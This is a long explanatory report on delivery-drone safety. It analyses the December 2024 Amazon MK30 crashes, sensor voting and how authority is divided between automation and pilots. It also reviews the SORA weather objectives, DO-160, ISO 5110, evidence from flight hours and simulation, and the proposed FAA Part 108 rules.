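Developers can best answer this objection by retesting every known hazard after each change and limiting what any one error can do. The Orca needed its disarm command only on or near the ground. If the software had rejected the command at cruising height, neither the filter nor the switch could have stopped the motors there. The manufacturer was considering this change.

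### The two MK30 crashes of December 2024

Shortly before 10 a.m. on December 16, 2024, an MK30 returned to its pad at Pendleton after a test delivery. At 217 feet (66 metres), it stopped all six motors and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet. Claims Journal published Bloomberg's account of the crashes as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025).

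The NTSB told the New York Post that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down", according to DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground*. The sources agree that the altitude reading was wrong and that it followed a software update, but they disagree about rain:

| Source | Cause | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB record WPR25LA063, as given in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* | An improper altitude indication from a recent software update led to the loss of engine power | Visual conditions |
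| NTSB documents, as described by Bloomberg in Claims Journal | Faulty lidar readings, after the update made the sensors easier for rain to confuse | Light rain |
| NTSB final report, as described by FLYING | Incorrect altitude indications during a test of a software upgrade | No rain in the area that day |

"Visual conditions" means that visibility and cloud were good enough to fly by sight, which is possible in light rain. A weather record can also miss a brief shower, so the accounts of the weather may not actually conflict. But the NTSB's probable cause does not mention rain, so headlines that blame rain go beyond that finding. An operating limit that kept the drones out of rain would have prevented both crashes if rain triggered the error, but if the day was dry, only better software or another sensor would have done so.

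All three objections to self-diagnosis apply here. The "landed" signal was a false alarm that triggered the most severe response available. It relied on the faulty altitude reading, and the error came with new software.

The case for self-diagnosis is weaker. As far as these accounts show, the link had not failed, and at a test range a person could have seen that the drone was still in the air. Only the argument about speed holds. An object falls from either height in less than four seconds, so no pilot could have corrected the mistake after the motors stopped.

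A person could have helped before that, because stopping the motors is rarely urgent at the end of a normal landing. A drone on its own pad can wait 30 seconds for a person to confirm the shutdown, with little risk if staff keep clear of the propellers. The same wait at 217 feet would have given a pilot time to notice that the drone was still flying.

The software could also have checked for itself whether the drone had landed by reducing thrust slightly before stopping the motors, because a drone still in the air would start to sink. If it had stopped them in the air anyway, the accelerometers would have shown free fall almost immediately. One second after the motors stopped, the drone would have fallen about five metres, with some 60 metres left in which to restart them. It is unclear whether the MK30 could restart its motors that quickly, but a pilot certainly could not have reacted in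 that time.

### The missing switches and Amazon's reply

Besides using lidar, the MK27 detected the ground directly with two "squat switches", metal prongs under its body that moved inwards on contact. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the drone was designed to confirm a landing only if two of these three sensors agreed. If both switches had been working, a false lidar reading in the air would not have been enough to confirm a landing.

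Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. Bloomberg could not establish why, but suggested that the reasons may have been cost, weight and a change in how the drone delivers. Amazon designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens, whereas the MK30 drops parcels from about 13 feet. Three people familiar with the drone told Bloomberg that keeping the switches as a backup might have prevented the crashes.

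Amazon called the report "misleading". Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. Kudrna also said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than its predecessor.

Amazon's reply is partly persuasive, because nobody tested an MK30 with switches under the same conditions, and the new software might have combined their signals differently. A switch can also stick. But under the MK27's vote, as Bloomberg describes it, a wrong lidar reading could not have stopped the motors by itself, and Amazon's reply does not address this.

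Amazon stopped deliveries on January 17, 2025. It said the December crashes were not the "primary reason" and blamed dust in a later post. Flights around Phoenix had shown that dust could interfere with an altitude sensor and, in very rare cases, give the drone a wrong height above the ground. Amazon said this had never caused a safety problem in flight. It then changed the drones to use several sensor inputs, so that one bad lidar reading could no longer cause an accident, but declined to explain how this works.

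On March 12, the FAA approved a plan for demonstration tests covering the altitude-sensing updates, according to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*. Deliveries resumed at the end of the month.

Amazon's post reports a total of 5,166 test flights. Even if all of them had used the revised software without a false landing signal, the true rate of false signals could still be as high as about one in 1,700 flights, at 95% confidence. At that rate, nearly 6,000 flights a day would produce three or four false signals. Everyday deliveries can provide much stronger evidence. Mint reports that Amazon's drones delivered hundreds of thousands of parcels in 2026. If 200,000 of those flights passed without a false signal, the upper limit on the rate would fall to about one in 67,000.

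### How much does a vote between sensors help?

Suppose each of three sensors wrongly signals "landed" once in 1,000 uses, and their errors are independent. A two-of-three vote goes wrong if at least two sensors err together:

3 × (1/1,000)² × (999/1,000) + (1/1,000)³ ≈ 3 in a million

That is more than 300 times better than one sensor. Now suppose that 10% of each sensor's errors have a cause that affects all three at once, such as ice or a fault in shared software. These common causes mislead the whole vote once in 10,000 uses:

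10% × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10,000

The remaining independent errors add only about 2.4 in a million. The vote is now about ten times better than a single sensor. At 6,000 landings a day, the drones would stop their motors in the air about four times a week, compared with once every eight weeks if all the errors were independent. The error rates are illustrative, but the pattern holds whenever independent errors are rare.

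Requiring all three sensors to agree does not solve the problem. If each sensor also misses a real landing once in 1,000 uses, with the same 10% share of common causes, the results are:

| Rule for stopping the motors | Stops them in the air, independent errors | Stops them in the air, 10% common causes | Fails to stop them on the ground, 10% common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
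| Two of three agree | 3 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| All three agree | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 1,000 |

A drone that fails to detect that it has landed may keep its propellers turning or climb again. An MK30 climbed again after reaching the ground in the February 2025 test described earlier, although Amazon reported no mechanical fault to the NTSB.

The MK27's three sensors were not fully independent either, because mud or ice could jam both switches, which would then outvote the lidar. But the switches respond to force and the lidar to reflected light, so rain or dust that causes a false lidar reading is unlikely to press the switches. They therefore added much more protection than a second lidar would have.

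Common causes of failure can also be hard to find from a list of parts. Amazon gives the example of a component and its backup that use the same power source. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds shared software, communication and calibration. A noise assessment published by the FAA describes the MK30's camera and avionics as having redundancy, but redundant sensors offer little protection if one faulty program interprets all their data.

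The same problem extends across a fleet. If each drone independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of making the landing error, the chance of two particular drones both making it would be one in a million. Two such crashes within four minutes, both after the update, are strong evidence of a shared cause. Human pilots make mistakes too, but are less likely to make the same one on every flight that morning. An operator can limit this risk by installing new software on a few drones first and stopping the others after an unexplained failure.

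### Four ways to divide the decision

The drone can advise the pilot, act unless the pilot vetoes it, act and then report, or act only when the link is lost. These options differ most when the pilot does not respond or cannot be reached.

| Division of authority | If the pilot does not respond | If the link fails | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone advises | The flight continues | The pilot receives no advice | Slow changes, with several safe choices |
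| It acts unless vetoed | It acts when the waiting time ends | It acts, and nobody can veto it | Returns and diversions with time to spare |
| It acts and reports | It has already acted | It acts, and the report arrives late or never | Failures that leave only seconds |
| It acts only when the link is lost | The flight continues | It acts | A last backup, alongside another division |

Software that only advises leaves the decision to the pilot, but the advice doesn't help if the pilot misses it. Advice would have suited the December landings, because a person could have confirmed that each drone was on the ground. At ten seconds per landing, confirming 6,000 landings a day would take about 17 hours of staff time. Keeping people attentive is harder, because a person who confirms thousands of correct landings may stop looking before the wrong one appears. In the wildfire experiment described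 earlier, nine of ten pilots followed every recommendation the software made.

A veto works only if the pilot has enough time and the drone accepts the command. Five seconds would have been too short for the pilots in NASA's experiment. The Bell crew responded in time, but the software rejected their commands.

Something similar happened at White Waltham Airfield, west of London, on April 2, 2024, when a Malloy T005 test drone veered off course as its pilot switched on automatic mode. The pilot shouted "kill, kill, kill" and tried to terminate the flight, but the software was designed to ignore termination commands from the main controller in that mode. A backup controller did terminate the flight, but the drone hit two parked aircraft on the way down. The operator later changed the software to accept the command. Dent describes the accident for CHIRP in *Drone FEEDBACK Edition 13*.

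When a drone may lose control within a second, the only option is to let it act first and report afterwards. This is also the most dangerous option when the diagnosis is wrong, as in the MK30 crashes. It is therefore much better suited to responses that are quick and easy to undo, such as switching to a backup controller, than to stopping the motors.

A drone that acts only when it loses its link avoids most false alarms, but it does not respond to any failure that happens while the link is working. Both MK30s could have had perfect radio contact throughout. The Fire Scout shows that the software may also fail to respond when the link is lost.

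No single division suits every failure, so the operator has to choose one for each. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for every monitor to have a threshold, a response, a deadline for that response and an authority responsible for the event. The survey leaves the values to the designer. For the delivery drone in the earlier examples, they might be:

| What the monitor checks | Threshold | Response | Deadline | Responsible authority |
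|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the drone still get home? | 60 seconds of spare time left | Return, or divert if the route home is unsafe | Before the spare time runs out | The drone, unless the pilot chooses another reachable site |
| Is the main controller losing control? | Two warning signs together | Switch to the backup controller | Half a second | The drone alone |
| Has the drone landed on its pad? | Two unlike sensors agree, and the drone stays still when thrust falls | Stop the motors | 30 seconds | The pilot confirms; without an answer, the motors keep running and the ground crew stays clear |
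| Can the camera see clearly before take-off? | It cannot read the markings on the pad | Stay on the ground | Before launch | A maintenance supervisor |

Writing out the deadline reveals a fault in the December 2024 landing logic. The software stopped the motors without checking first, although there was plenty of time to do so. The survey also requires designers to specify what happens when a monitor itself fails. If a landing sensor fails in the air, the motors should keep running.

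### Who may overrule a drone that will not fly?

A drone that fails a check before take-off is already in a safe place. An operator who overrules it gains a delivery but may lose the drone or injure someone, so the person who decides should have no stake in keeping to the schedule. Before the White Waltham flight, for example, the drone had no satellite signal, so the crew could not set the electronic boundary meant to keep it inside the test area. The pilot first refused to fly, but changed his mind partly because the rules for that type of flight did not require a boundary and an earlier flight had gone ahead without one. CHIRP's reviewers saw commercial pressure as a possible factor.

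Afterwards the operator retrained its test team on how to get an exemption from the chief test pilot and gave remote pilots more power to refuse flights they considered unsafe. A similar arrangement is sensible for automatic refusals. Anyone on the crew should be able to keep a drone on the ground, but only a named person outside the crew should be able to release it. That person needs evidence that the monitor is wrong, such as a clean lens and a second test that passes. An earlier flight that ended well is weak evidence, because the same fault may have done no harm that time.

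In the air, the remote pilot has to have this power, because finding a supervisor takes too long. The pilot should be able to change the landing site, choose a safer response or take manual control. Cancelling the response should be harder, and the software should show the pilot the risk of doing so, for example "90 seconds of battery left". Where the monitor may be wrong, as with the Bell drone's battery, the pilot can compare the monitor's reading with an independent one before cancelling. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also recommends that operators record each transfer of control, including who took over, when, and on what information.

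These records would show how often people were right to overrule the drone. If a fleet flies 6,000 times a day and its monitors refuse 1% of flights, someone has to deal with 60 refusals every day. If inspections show that nearly all of them were false, the operator should correct the threshold, because a supervisor who routinely overrules false refusals will probably overrule a correct one as well.

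## What must designers show about wind, rain and light?

A supervisor needs to know what weather a grounded drone can handle before deciding whether to release it, and a regulator needs to know before allowing it to fly at all. SORA requires someone to document the drone's weather limits and show that it works within them. The operation's SAIL determines how much proof the regulator expects.

### How an operation gets its SAIL

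The SAIL combines two scores, one for people on the ground and one for crewed aircraft. The UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* explains how to work out both. The ground score depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density beneath the flight area and its buffer. A drone up to three metres across and no faster than 35 m/s scores 3 over areas with up to 5 people per square kilometre. Each tenfold rise in density adds one, so the same drone scores 6 over a suburb with up to 5,000.

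The operator can lower the score by protecting people. It falls by one if the drone would not break through the roof or walls of an ordinary house, and by one or two more if a parachute or similar device softens the impact. If the suburban flight gets a one-point reduction for each, its final ground score is 4.

The air score runs from a, where the drone is very unlikely to meet a crewed aircraft, to d, which covers airspace full of airliners. Uncontrolled airspace in the UK starts at c. An operator can argue for a lower score, for example by showing that few aircraft use the area. The two scores then give the SAIL:

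| Final ground score | Air score a | Air score b | Air score c | Air score d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The suburban flight is therefore SAIL 4 with an air score of c and SAIL 3 with a score of b. A flight by the same drone over countryside with up to 500 people per square kilometre is SAIL 2 with an air score of b.

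Weather affects this calculation only indirectly, through the size of the buffer. Two drones with the same size, speed and route get the same SAIL, even if one flies in strong winds all winter and the other flies only on calm days. OSO 24, the objective on designing for bad weather, applies only from SAIL 3 upwards, so it does not apply to the countryside flight, even in strong winds.

In July 2026 the CAA revised its version of SORA. According to Unmanned Airspace's *UK CAA publishes new AMC and GM*, an operator can now also lower the ground score by limiting the drone's speed, mechanically or in software. The drone must still be able to fly fast enough to return home against the wind. The summary lists changes to the containment rules but none to the two weather objectives.

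### OSO 23: writing the limits down

The UK CAA's *OSO 23* has two requirements:

- The flight manual, or an equivalent document, must define the environmental conditions for safe operation.
- Those conditions must include the ones that the drone's designer provides, if there are any.

These requirements are the same at every SAIL, and only the checking changes. At SAIL 1 and 2, the operator declares that it complies and provides evidence, which the CAA may examine. At SAIL 3 and 4, the CAA always examines the evidence. At SAIL 5 and 6, it also checks later that the operator still complies.

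The objective's full title describes conditions that are "defined, measurable and adhered to", but the two requirements cover only the definition. Adherence comes under other objectives, mainly OSO 8 on procedures and OSO 9 on crew training, which both cover critical environmental conditions. Measurability gets much less attention. A manual can give a wind limit of 12 m/s without specifying whether this is an average or a gust, or whether it applies at the launch site or at flight height, where the wind is usually stronger. A rain limit is even harder to apply, because rainfall is difficult to measure accurately even at a single site.

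A battery fault left the Poole drone unable to cope with wind that its manual allowed. OSO 23 does not expressly call for a second wind limit that applies after a fault, but a careful designer would still provide one, because a remote pilot is most likely to need a limit when something has already gone wrong.

EASA's wording of OSO 23 goes further on procedures, with criteria for checking the weather before and during the flight, keeping a simple record of the checks, and training crews to assess weather. Much of this overlaps with OSO 8 and OSO 9, so a European operator may not have more to do in practice.

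### OSO 24: working within the limits

At SAIL 3, the UK CAA's *OSO 24* requires a design that performs "as intended" in the conditions listed in the flight manual. The applicant, usually the operator, must provide evidence of this from tests, analysis, simulation, inspection, a design review or experience in service. An applicant can also rely on a SAIL mark, a certificate that the CAA grants to a particular drone configuration, but must then show that the designer considered the conditions of the planned operation. A certificate based on tests at an inland airfield would not be enough for flights along an exposed coast unless the designer had allowed for coastal wind.

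From SAIL 4 upwards, the designer must develop the drone using a standard or other method that the CAA accepts. The CAA then assesses the evidence and later checks that the drone still complies.

Oddly, the CAA does not carry the SAIL 3 requirement up to the higher levels. A SAIL 4 drone must meet an accepted standard, but OSO 24 does not expressly require it to perform as intended in the conditions in its own flight manual. The CAA can close this gap by accepting only standards that cover those conditions, but it would be simpler to keep the SAIL 3 requirement and add the standard to it.

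The EU version differs in several ways:

| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Design requirement at SAIL 3 | Perform as intended in the conditions in the flight manual | Limit the effect of those conditions |
| Evidence at SAIL 3 | Evidence from the applicant, who may use a SAIL mark | Evidence from the designer, with a statement that the drone complies with EASA's published method |
| Evidence at SAIL 4 | Evidence that the CAA assesses | A design verification report from EASA |
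| Evidence at SAIL 5 and 6 | Evidence that the CAA assesses | A full or restricted type certificate from EASA |
| Flight hours as an alternative | Possible at SAIL 3 and 4 | Possible at SAIL 3 only |

The difference between the EU and UK wording at SAIL 3 could affect designs. Suppose rain within the drone's limits blinds its camera, and it switches to satellite navigation and lands safely. The designer has limited the effect of the rain, which fits the EU wording. Under the UK wording, compliance depends on what the designer intended. The drone has performed as intended if the manual describes this switch as the normal response to rain, but not if the designer promised deliveries in rain. The UK wording is stricter, but a designer can satisfy it by promising less performance in the manual.

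The EU also gives designers a larger role. At SAIL 3, they declare compliance themselves on a form attached to EASA's published method. A task force set up in November 2022 has been developing these methods, according to sUAS News' *Means of compliance (MoC) for the design of UAS* (2024). A national authority may accept the designer's declaration, which saves every operator of the same drone from repeating the work, but the authority may never see the wind or rain tests.

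Both versions come from SORA 2.5, which JARUS released in May 2024. EASA told consultees that it had made few amendments, to suit EU rules. The clearest amendments concern approvals. JARUS cannot certify drones and leaves the checking to each country's authority, whereas the EU version calls for EASA's own reports and certificates. According to JARUS, a Swiss regulator and an employee of the delivery company Wing led the task force behind the main text and the annex on safety objectives. Companies that must meet the objectives therefore helped write them, which brings practical knowledge but also an interest in keeping the tests affordable.

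### Nobody has to mention light

The CAA's guidance to OSO 23 gives wind, rain, icing and strong radio fields that can interfere with electronics as examples of environmental conditions. It does not mention light, but these are only examples, so an operator can add darkness or glare. EASA's glossary gives a similar list of weather, electromagnetic interference, vibration and noise, although its wider definition of "environment" covers anything outside a system that can affect it.

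The omission in OSO 23 carries over to OSO 24. At SAIL 3, the designer has to show that the drone works in the conditions in the flight manual, so if the manual has no limit for light, nobody has to test the drone against one. The EU version is slightly more helpful because its heading for OSO 24 gives "adequate sensors" as an example of what the objective covers. JARUS used the same phrase in the first edition of *SORA Annex E* in 2019, but the CAA's heading omits it.

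American rules deal with visibility more directly. Part 107 requires a flight visibility of at least three miles from the control station, judged by unlit objects in daylight and by lit ones at night. By the fog formula given earlier, an object 50 metres from a camera keeps about 97% of its contrast when visibility is three miles, so the rule protects a camera well from fog near the pilot but is less useful if the drone flies into a fog bank several miles away. The rule also doesn't address low sun or darkness, and a clear, dark night easily meets it because street lamps are visible from far away.

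At night, Part 107 also requires anti-collision lights visible from three miles away. These lights make the drone visible to crewed aircraft. They do not help the drone's own camera find a landing pad, and a bright flashing light may produce glare in mist. The FAA can waive both the visibility and the lighting rules. Part 107 covers only drones weighing less than 55 pounds at take-off, so it does not apply to Amazon's heavier MK30.

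European product rules come closer to filling the gap. They put drones of 250 grams or less in class C0, heavier ones in C1 to C3 and model aircraft in C4, as the UK CAA's *Review of UK UAS Regulations Opinion and Instructions Document* explains. The EU's product regulation, 2019/945, requires the user manual for a drone in one of these classes to give its operating limits, including those for weather and for day and night use, so the manufacturer must at least consider darkness. However, many drones that operators fly under SORA have no class mark, and a manual can permit night flights without stating how well the camera works at night.

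Dividing time into day and night is also too crude for judging how a camera will perform. EASA defines night as the period when the centre of the sun is more than 6 degrees below the horizon. At British latitudes, night therefore begins half an hour or more after sunset, and on a clear evening the light falls roughly a hundredfold between sunset and then, while it is still legally day. If a camera lengthens its exposure to match, from 0.1 to 10 milliseconds, the blur in the earlier example of a drone at 20 metres and 10 m/s grows from 0.04 pixels to 4.

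A better limit would use something the drone or its crew can measure. The manual could give the lowest light level at which the camera can still find the pad, and the smallest safe angle between the camera's view and the sun. A designer could test both by landing on the same pad repeatedly during one sunset.

### DO-160: surviving rain and reading through it

DO-160 is a collection of laboratory tests for aircraft equipment, published by the US standards organisation RTCA. The conditions tested include temperature, air pressure, humidity, vibration, water, ice, dust, lightning and electrical interference. The water tests range from condensation and drips to spray and a steady stream. A manufacturer chooses the categories that suit the equipment and where it will be installed on the aircraft.

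The CAA suggests several questions for applicants who want to use such tests as evidence:

- Is there a declaration that states the levels to which the manufacturer tested the equipment?
- Did the tests follow a suitable standard, such as DO-160?
- Do they cover every condition that the drone is likely to meet?
- If the tests did not follow a recognised standard, did a laboratory with the right experience carry them out?

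If any equipment is only partly qualified or not qualified at all, the applicant should assume the lowest level of integrity, SORA's term for how well a measure reduces risk. This precaution is sensible because one unprotected connector can cause a waterproof autopilot to fail.

Under DO-160, the equipment's own performance standard defines what counts as passing. If that standard only requires a working video signal, a camera can pass a spray test with drops all over its lens, because the electronics stay dry and the signal is normal. But a neural network using that image may miss the landing pad or detect one that isn't there. If rain did cause false readings from the MK30's altitude sensors in December 2024, that was the same kind of failure.

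To use a water test as evidence that a drone can perceive its surroundings, the designer has to add a perception task. For example, the drone's own flight software could try to locate a printed landing pad through the spray, using the camera, while engineers record how often it misses the pad or gets its position wrong. The test should continue after the spray stops, because drops left on the lens can still spoil the image. Even this test would not reproduce the airflow around a moving drone. DO-160 also has no test for glare or darkness.

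Neither the CAA nor EASA requires the DO-160 water test for SAIL 3 flights in rain. The rain only has to be within the limits the designer planned for, so a designer can allow drizzle and exclude anything heavier. This is proportionate for a small drone and avoids paying for tests in rain it will never fly in. But the crew must then notice when drizzle has turned into rain over a route several miles long.

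### ISO 5110: a test without a pass mark

Equipment tests cannot show how a complete drone behaves in the air. According to *Test method for flight stability of multi-copter UA*, from the British standards body BSI, the proposal for a new test of multirotors in wind and rain noted that performance standards were generally limited to individual components. The proposal led to ISO 5110, which the International Organization for Standardization published in August 2023.

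ISO's *Test method for flight stability of a multi-copter unmanned aircraft system (UAS)* (2023) gives procedures for measuring how stably a complete multirotor flies in wind and rain. It covers commercial drones from 250 grams to just under 150 kilograms, a range that includes both a camera drone and an MK30. But a multirotor test is a poor fit for a drone that cruises on wings, because strong wind affects it differently.

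ISO 5110 contains no numerical criteria for stability. A test method like this can show that one controller holds position in gusts better than another, but not whether either is good enough. An inspection drone two metres from a wall may need the better one, while a delivery drone at 100 metres would be safe with either.

The designer has to choose the pass mark before the test. For example, the drone might have to stay within one metre of its position for ten minutes in a 12 m/s wind, with no motor above 85% of its maximum thrust. The thrust limit rules out a drone that hovers steadily but has almost no thrust in reserve. A stability test is weak evidence about perception, because a drone that holds its position by satellite navigation can stay steady even when its camera is blinded.

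Standard tests do not fully cover icing. BSI's *Test methods for civil multi-copter unmanned aircraft system*, a broader standard for testing complete multirotors, excludes snow and icing and leaves them to manufacturers' own procedures. DO-160 has an icing test for equipment, but it does not measure how much thrust a propeller loses as ice builds up. A manufacturer without such data can rule out flight in icing conditions in the flight manual, but the crew then has to predict where ice will form.

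### What 3,000 hours can prove

A designer can also rely on flight experience. The CAA gives 3,000 flight hours as an example of enough evidence for OSO 24 at SAIL 3. This figure comes from EASA's scale of flight hours without a failure: at least 30 for SAIL 1, 300 for SAIL 2 and 3,000 for SAIL 3.

If failures occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of getting through the test without one is

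chance of no failure = e^(−failure rate × hours)

This chance falls to 5% when the failure rate multiplied by the hours equals about 3. After a clean test, a designer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that

failure rate < 3 / hours

For a 3,000-hour test, the limit is one failure in 1,000 hours. A drone with that failure rate would pass the test only one time in 20.

The result applies to the mix of weather in which the drone flew. If only 60 of the 3,000 hours were near the wind limit, the claim for those conditions weakens to a failure rate below 3/60 per hour, or less than one failure every 20 hours. A drone that failed on average once every 100 hours near the limit would still have a 55% chance of completing the 60 hours without a failure.

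The overall failure rate from the test is still valid for an operator whose flights include the same 2% of strong wind, because failures near the limit would add only one failure per 5,000 hours to the average. But at a windier site where the drone spends 20% of its time near the limit, the same weakness would cause one failure per 500 hours, twice the rate that the test had seemed to rule out.

EASA partly anticipates this by requiring test flights to represent the planned operation fully, with test points at the operating limits and at the "corners" of the drone's range, where several limits meet. But it does not set a minimum number of hours for each corner. Supporting a rate of one in 1,000 near the wind limit alone would take 3,000 hours of flying in those conditions. If only 2% of flying is that windy, the total rises to 150,000 hours. A fleet flying 1,500 hours a day would need 100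 days, while a small manufacturer might never fly that many hours. It could do better by seeking out windy days, or by using its limited hours to measure thrust reserve and drift instead of counting crashes.

Flight hours logged on one windy afternoon are also weaker evidence than the same number spread over a winter, which would include more kinds of gust. Thirty drones flying for two hours each log 60 hours in an afternoon, but they all meet the same front from the same direction.

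The count also has to stop at a failure. If a designer keeps restarting until one run of 3,000 hours is free of failures, even an unsafe drone will eventually pass. Restarting is fair only after the designer has found and corrected the cause. A software update raises a similar problem, because the earlier hours belong to a different version of the drone. EASA's rules require the designer to confirm that any configuration change does not undermine the test. The MK30 crashes followed an update, so a designer should have to support that confirmation with new tests in the conditions the change affects.

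EASA considers the method infeasible from SAIL 4 upwards, but the CAA allows it at SAIL 4. If the scale continued, SAIL 4 would require 30,000 flight hours, which a fleet flying 1,500 hours a day would reach in 20 days. The method is therefore no longer impractical for the largest companies, but as the risk rises, it matters more how many of those hours were flown in windy, wet or dark conditions.

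In the EU, operators can also use flight hours to apply to fly over busier areas. An operator with a SAIL 2 authorisation for areas of up to 500 people per square kilometre can apply to fly at SAIL 3 over areas of up to 5,000 once it has flown 3,000 hours without losing control. All other operating conditions must stay the same, and the operator must deal with any new hazards in the busier area, such as wind around buildings. At Brixton, the drone began to drift as it rose out of the shelter of the buildings, and thousands of hours over open farmland would not have tested it in those conditions.

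### When the weather is simulated

With simulation, engineers don't have to wait for bad weather. They can fly a virtual drone through the same gust repeatedly, or combine fog, a headwind and a weak battery, without risking anyone. At SAIL 3, the CAA and EASA accept simulation as evidence, but whoever relies on it must justify the validity of the simulated environment.

The two regulators do not specify what makes a good justification. The most convincing would compare the simulation with real flights. If a real drone leans 11° in an 8 m/s wind and its motors run at 60%, the virtual one should do the same. For rain, the simulation has to reproduce what reaches the sensor. The standard fog formula does not model water on the lens, so a camera that performs well in simulated fog may still fail in real drizzle.

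At least some of the real flights used to check the simulation have to take place close to the wind limit, because a simulation that is accurate in moderate wind can still be wrong in stronger wind. Suppose engineers adjust the simulated drag until it matches flights at an airspeed of 8 m/s. If real drag grows with the square of airspeed, it is 2.25 times as large at 12 m/s. A simulation that assumes drag grows in direct proportion to airspeed predicts only 1.5 times as much, which is a third too little. It would show the drone flying home in a wind that would actually carry it away.

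## What do the rules say about automatic fail-safes, lost links and learned perception?

Tests and simulations cover the weather a designer expected, but the rules on automatic responses, command links and software also have to cover drones that meet unexpected conditions.

The biggest pending change is in the United States, where the FAA (2025) proposed Part 108 on August 7, 2025. It would set rules for routine low-altitude flights beyond visual line of sight, which now require a waiver from Part 107. By law, the FAA must issue the final version by December 7, 2026. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major rules, has been reviewing it since July 10, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The details below therefore come from the proposal.

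### What Part 108 would change

Part 107 makes an individual pilot responsible for each flight, whereas Part 108 would make the operator responsible. Pilot Institute, a company that trains drone pilots, describes two new roles. An operations supervisor would have final authority over the safety of all the operator's flights, and a flight coordinator would monitor the drones, often several at once. The coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience with the model but no pilot certificate. The police pilot at Crawley who stopped his drone's motors by mistake had just over four hours on his model, slightly less than that minimum.

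The FAA proposes dropping the certificate because, with more automation, "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease". It adds that the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention to keep flights safe, according to a passage of the proposal read out by DroneXL (2025), a drone news site.

The proposal would also require "simplified user interaction", which means coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems instead of flying the drone directly, according to a survey of public comments by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Coordinators could presumably still order a drone to return or land, but could not steer it around a tree by hand.

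The accidents described earlier suggest that losing manual control matters less than it seems. At Poole the pilot tried to fly home by hand, but the drone could not make headway in the wind. The Bell crew at Mineral Wells needed only to move the landing point, which is a high-level command, but the software rejected it. The survey drone that lost a wing is a better argument for manual control, because its automatic return may have been too fast for its structure. Even so, a command to slow down might have been enough. A coordinator without manual control therefore needs at least commands to change the speed, height and landing site, and software that carries them out.

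According to Pilot Institute, the proposed rule requires a drone to be able to fly stably in normal and abnormal conditions, despite weather or equipment failure. No drone can do this in every wind. A multirotor can also stay stable, level and under control while wind faster than its top airspeed carries it away from home. The rule's effect in bad weather will depend on the limits in the manual that it requires manufacturers to publish.

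The manual must also give the number of drones that one coordinator may supervise. A manufacturer that based this number on workload in calm weather would probably set it too high. Wing's pilots had a low workload with about 76 simulated drones in the air, but several pilots had missed a change in the wind during an earlier session with fewer drones. A more useful test would have a weather front reach the whole fleet at once.

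The proposal also includes "conformance monitoring", a real-time check of whether an aircraft is following its declared plan. This check could catch a drone that the wind has pushed off its route, but it would not catch a drone that stays on its route with a blinded camera.

Larger or riskier operations would face more scrutiny. According to Pilot Institute, an operator could deliver parcels under a simple permit with up to 100 drones of no more than 55 pounds each. Amazon's heavier MK30 would need an operating certificate, which covers delivery drones of up to 110 pounds and requires a training programme, a safety management system and an assessment of communications and ground risk.

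Operators would have to tell the FAA about unplanned or precautionary landings, any loss of control or communication, and each drone's flight hours. The FAA could then calculate how often each model lands early, but it would learn little about the effect of weather unless the reports also included the wind, rain and light at the time.

### Lost links under the US proposal

The law firm Pillsbury says operators would have to ensure reliable communications and have procedures for a lost link. The proposed text, quoted by Unmanned Systems Technology, requires "adequate communications coverage and availability" before the flight.

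Requiring a lost-link procedure does not make the procedure safe. The Goodwood drone's procedure was to level off and hold the last throttle setting, and the drone climbed to 8,000 feet. A good rule would require the operator to show where the drone would end up if it lost its link at any point on the route, including in the strongest permitted wind.

"Adequate" is also hard to check. Autonomy Global's *Clear Words, Safer Skies* criticises the lack of a threshold and suggests, as an example, a link available more than 99% of the time with a delay of at most 250 milliseconds. The delay limit is realistic. The commercial 5G link in Sivas usually met it easily, although the drone there flew low and close to its pilot.

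A limit on the longest gap in the link would protect a remote abort better than the 99% figure, which limits only the average. On a 15-minute flight, 99% allows nine seconds without a link. Nine separate one-second gaps would hardly delay an abort, but a single nine-second gap would take 72 seconds from the time the drone in the earlier tailwind example has to spare for a return. If the 99% is averaged across a fleet, one flight in 100 could have no link at all, which is 60 flights a day at Amazon's present scale.

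The proposal is stricter about radio spectrum. Pilot Institute reports that it would bar a drone flying within a mile of a group of ten or more people from using radio equipment approved for unlicensed bands, which Wi-Fi also uses. DJI objects that most drones depend on these frequencies. It says operators can survey a site for interference before a flight and rely on the drone's fail-safes if interference occurs. DroneUp, a delivery company, wants licensed spectrum for the command link.

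DJI's argument holds for a drone with a safe automatic response and clear ground below. But interference tends to be worst where many people use radios, which is also where an automatic landing is more likely to hurt someone. Licensed spectrum reduces interference from other users, but it doesn't prevent a building between the drone and the antenna from blocking the signal, which is probably how the pilot lost contact at Brixton.

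### Who wants more proof?

The FAA calls its proposal "performance-based", meaning it sets the required results and leaves the methods open. Instead of obtaining a traditional airworthiness certificate for each drone, the manufacturer would declare that the design complies with a method the FAA has accepted. In *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, AUVSI, the main US trade body for uncrewed vehicles, favours industry-agreed standards over detailed rules.

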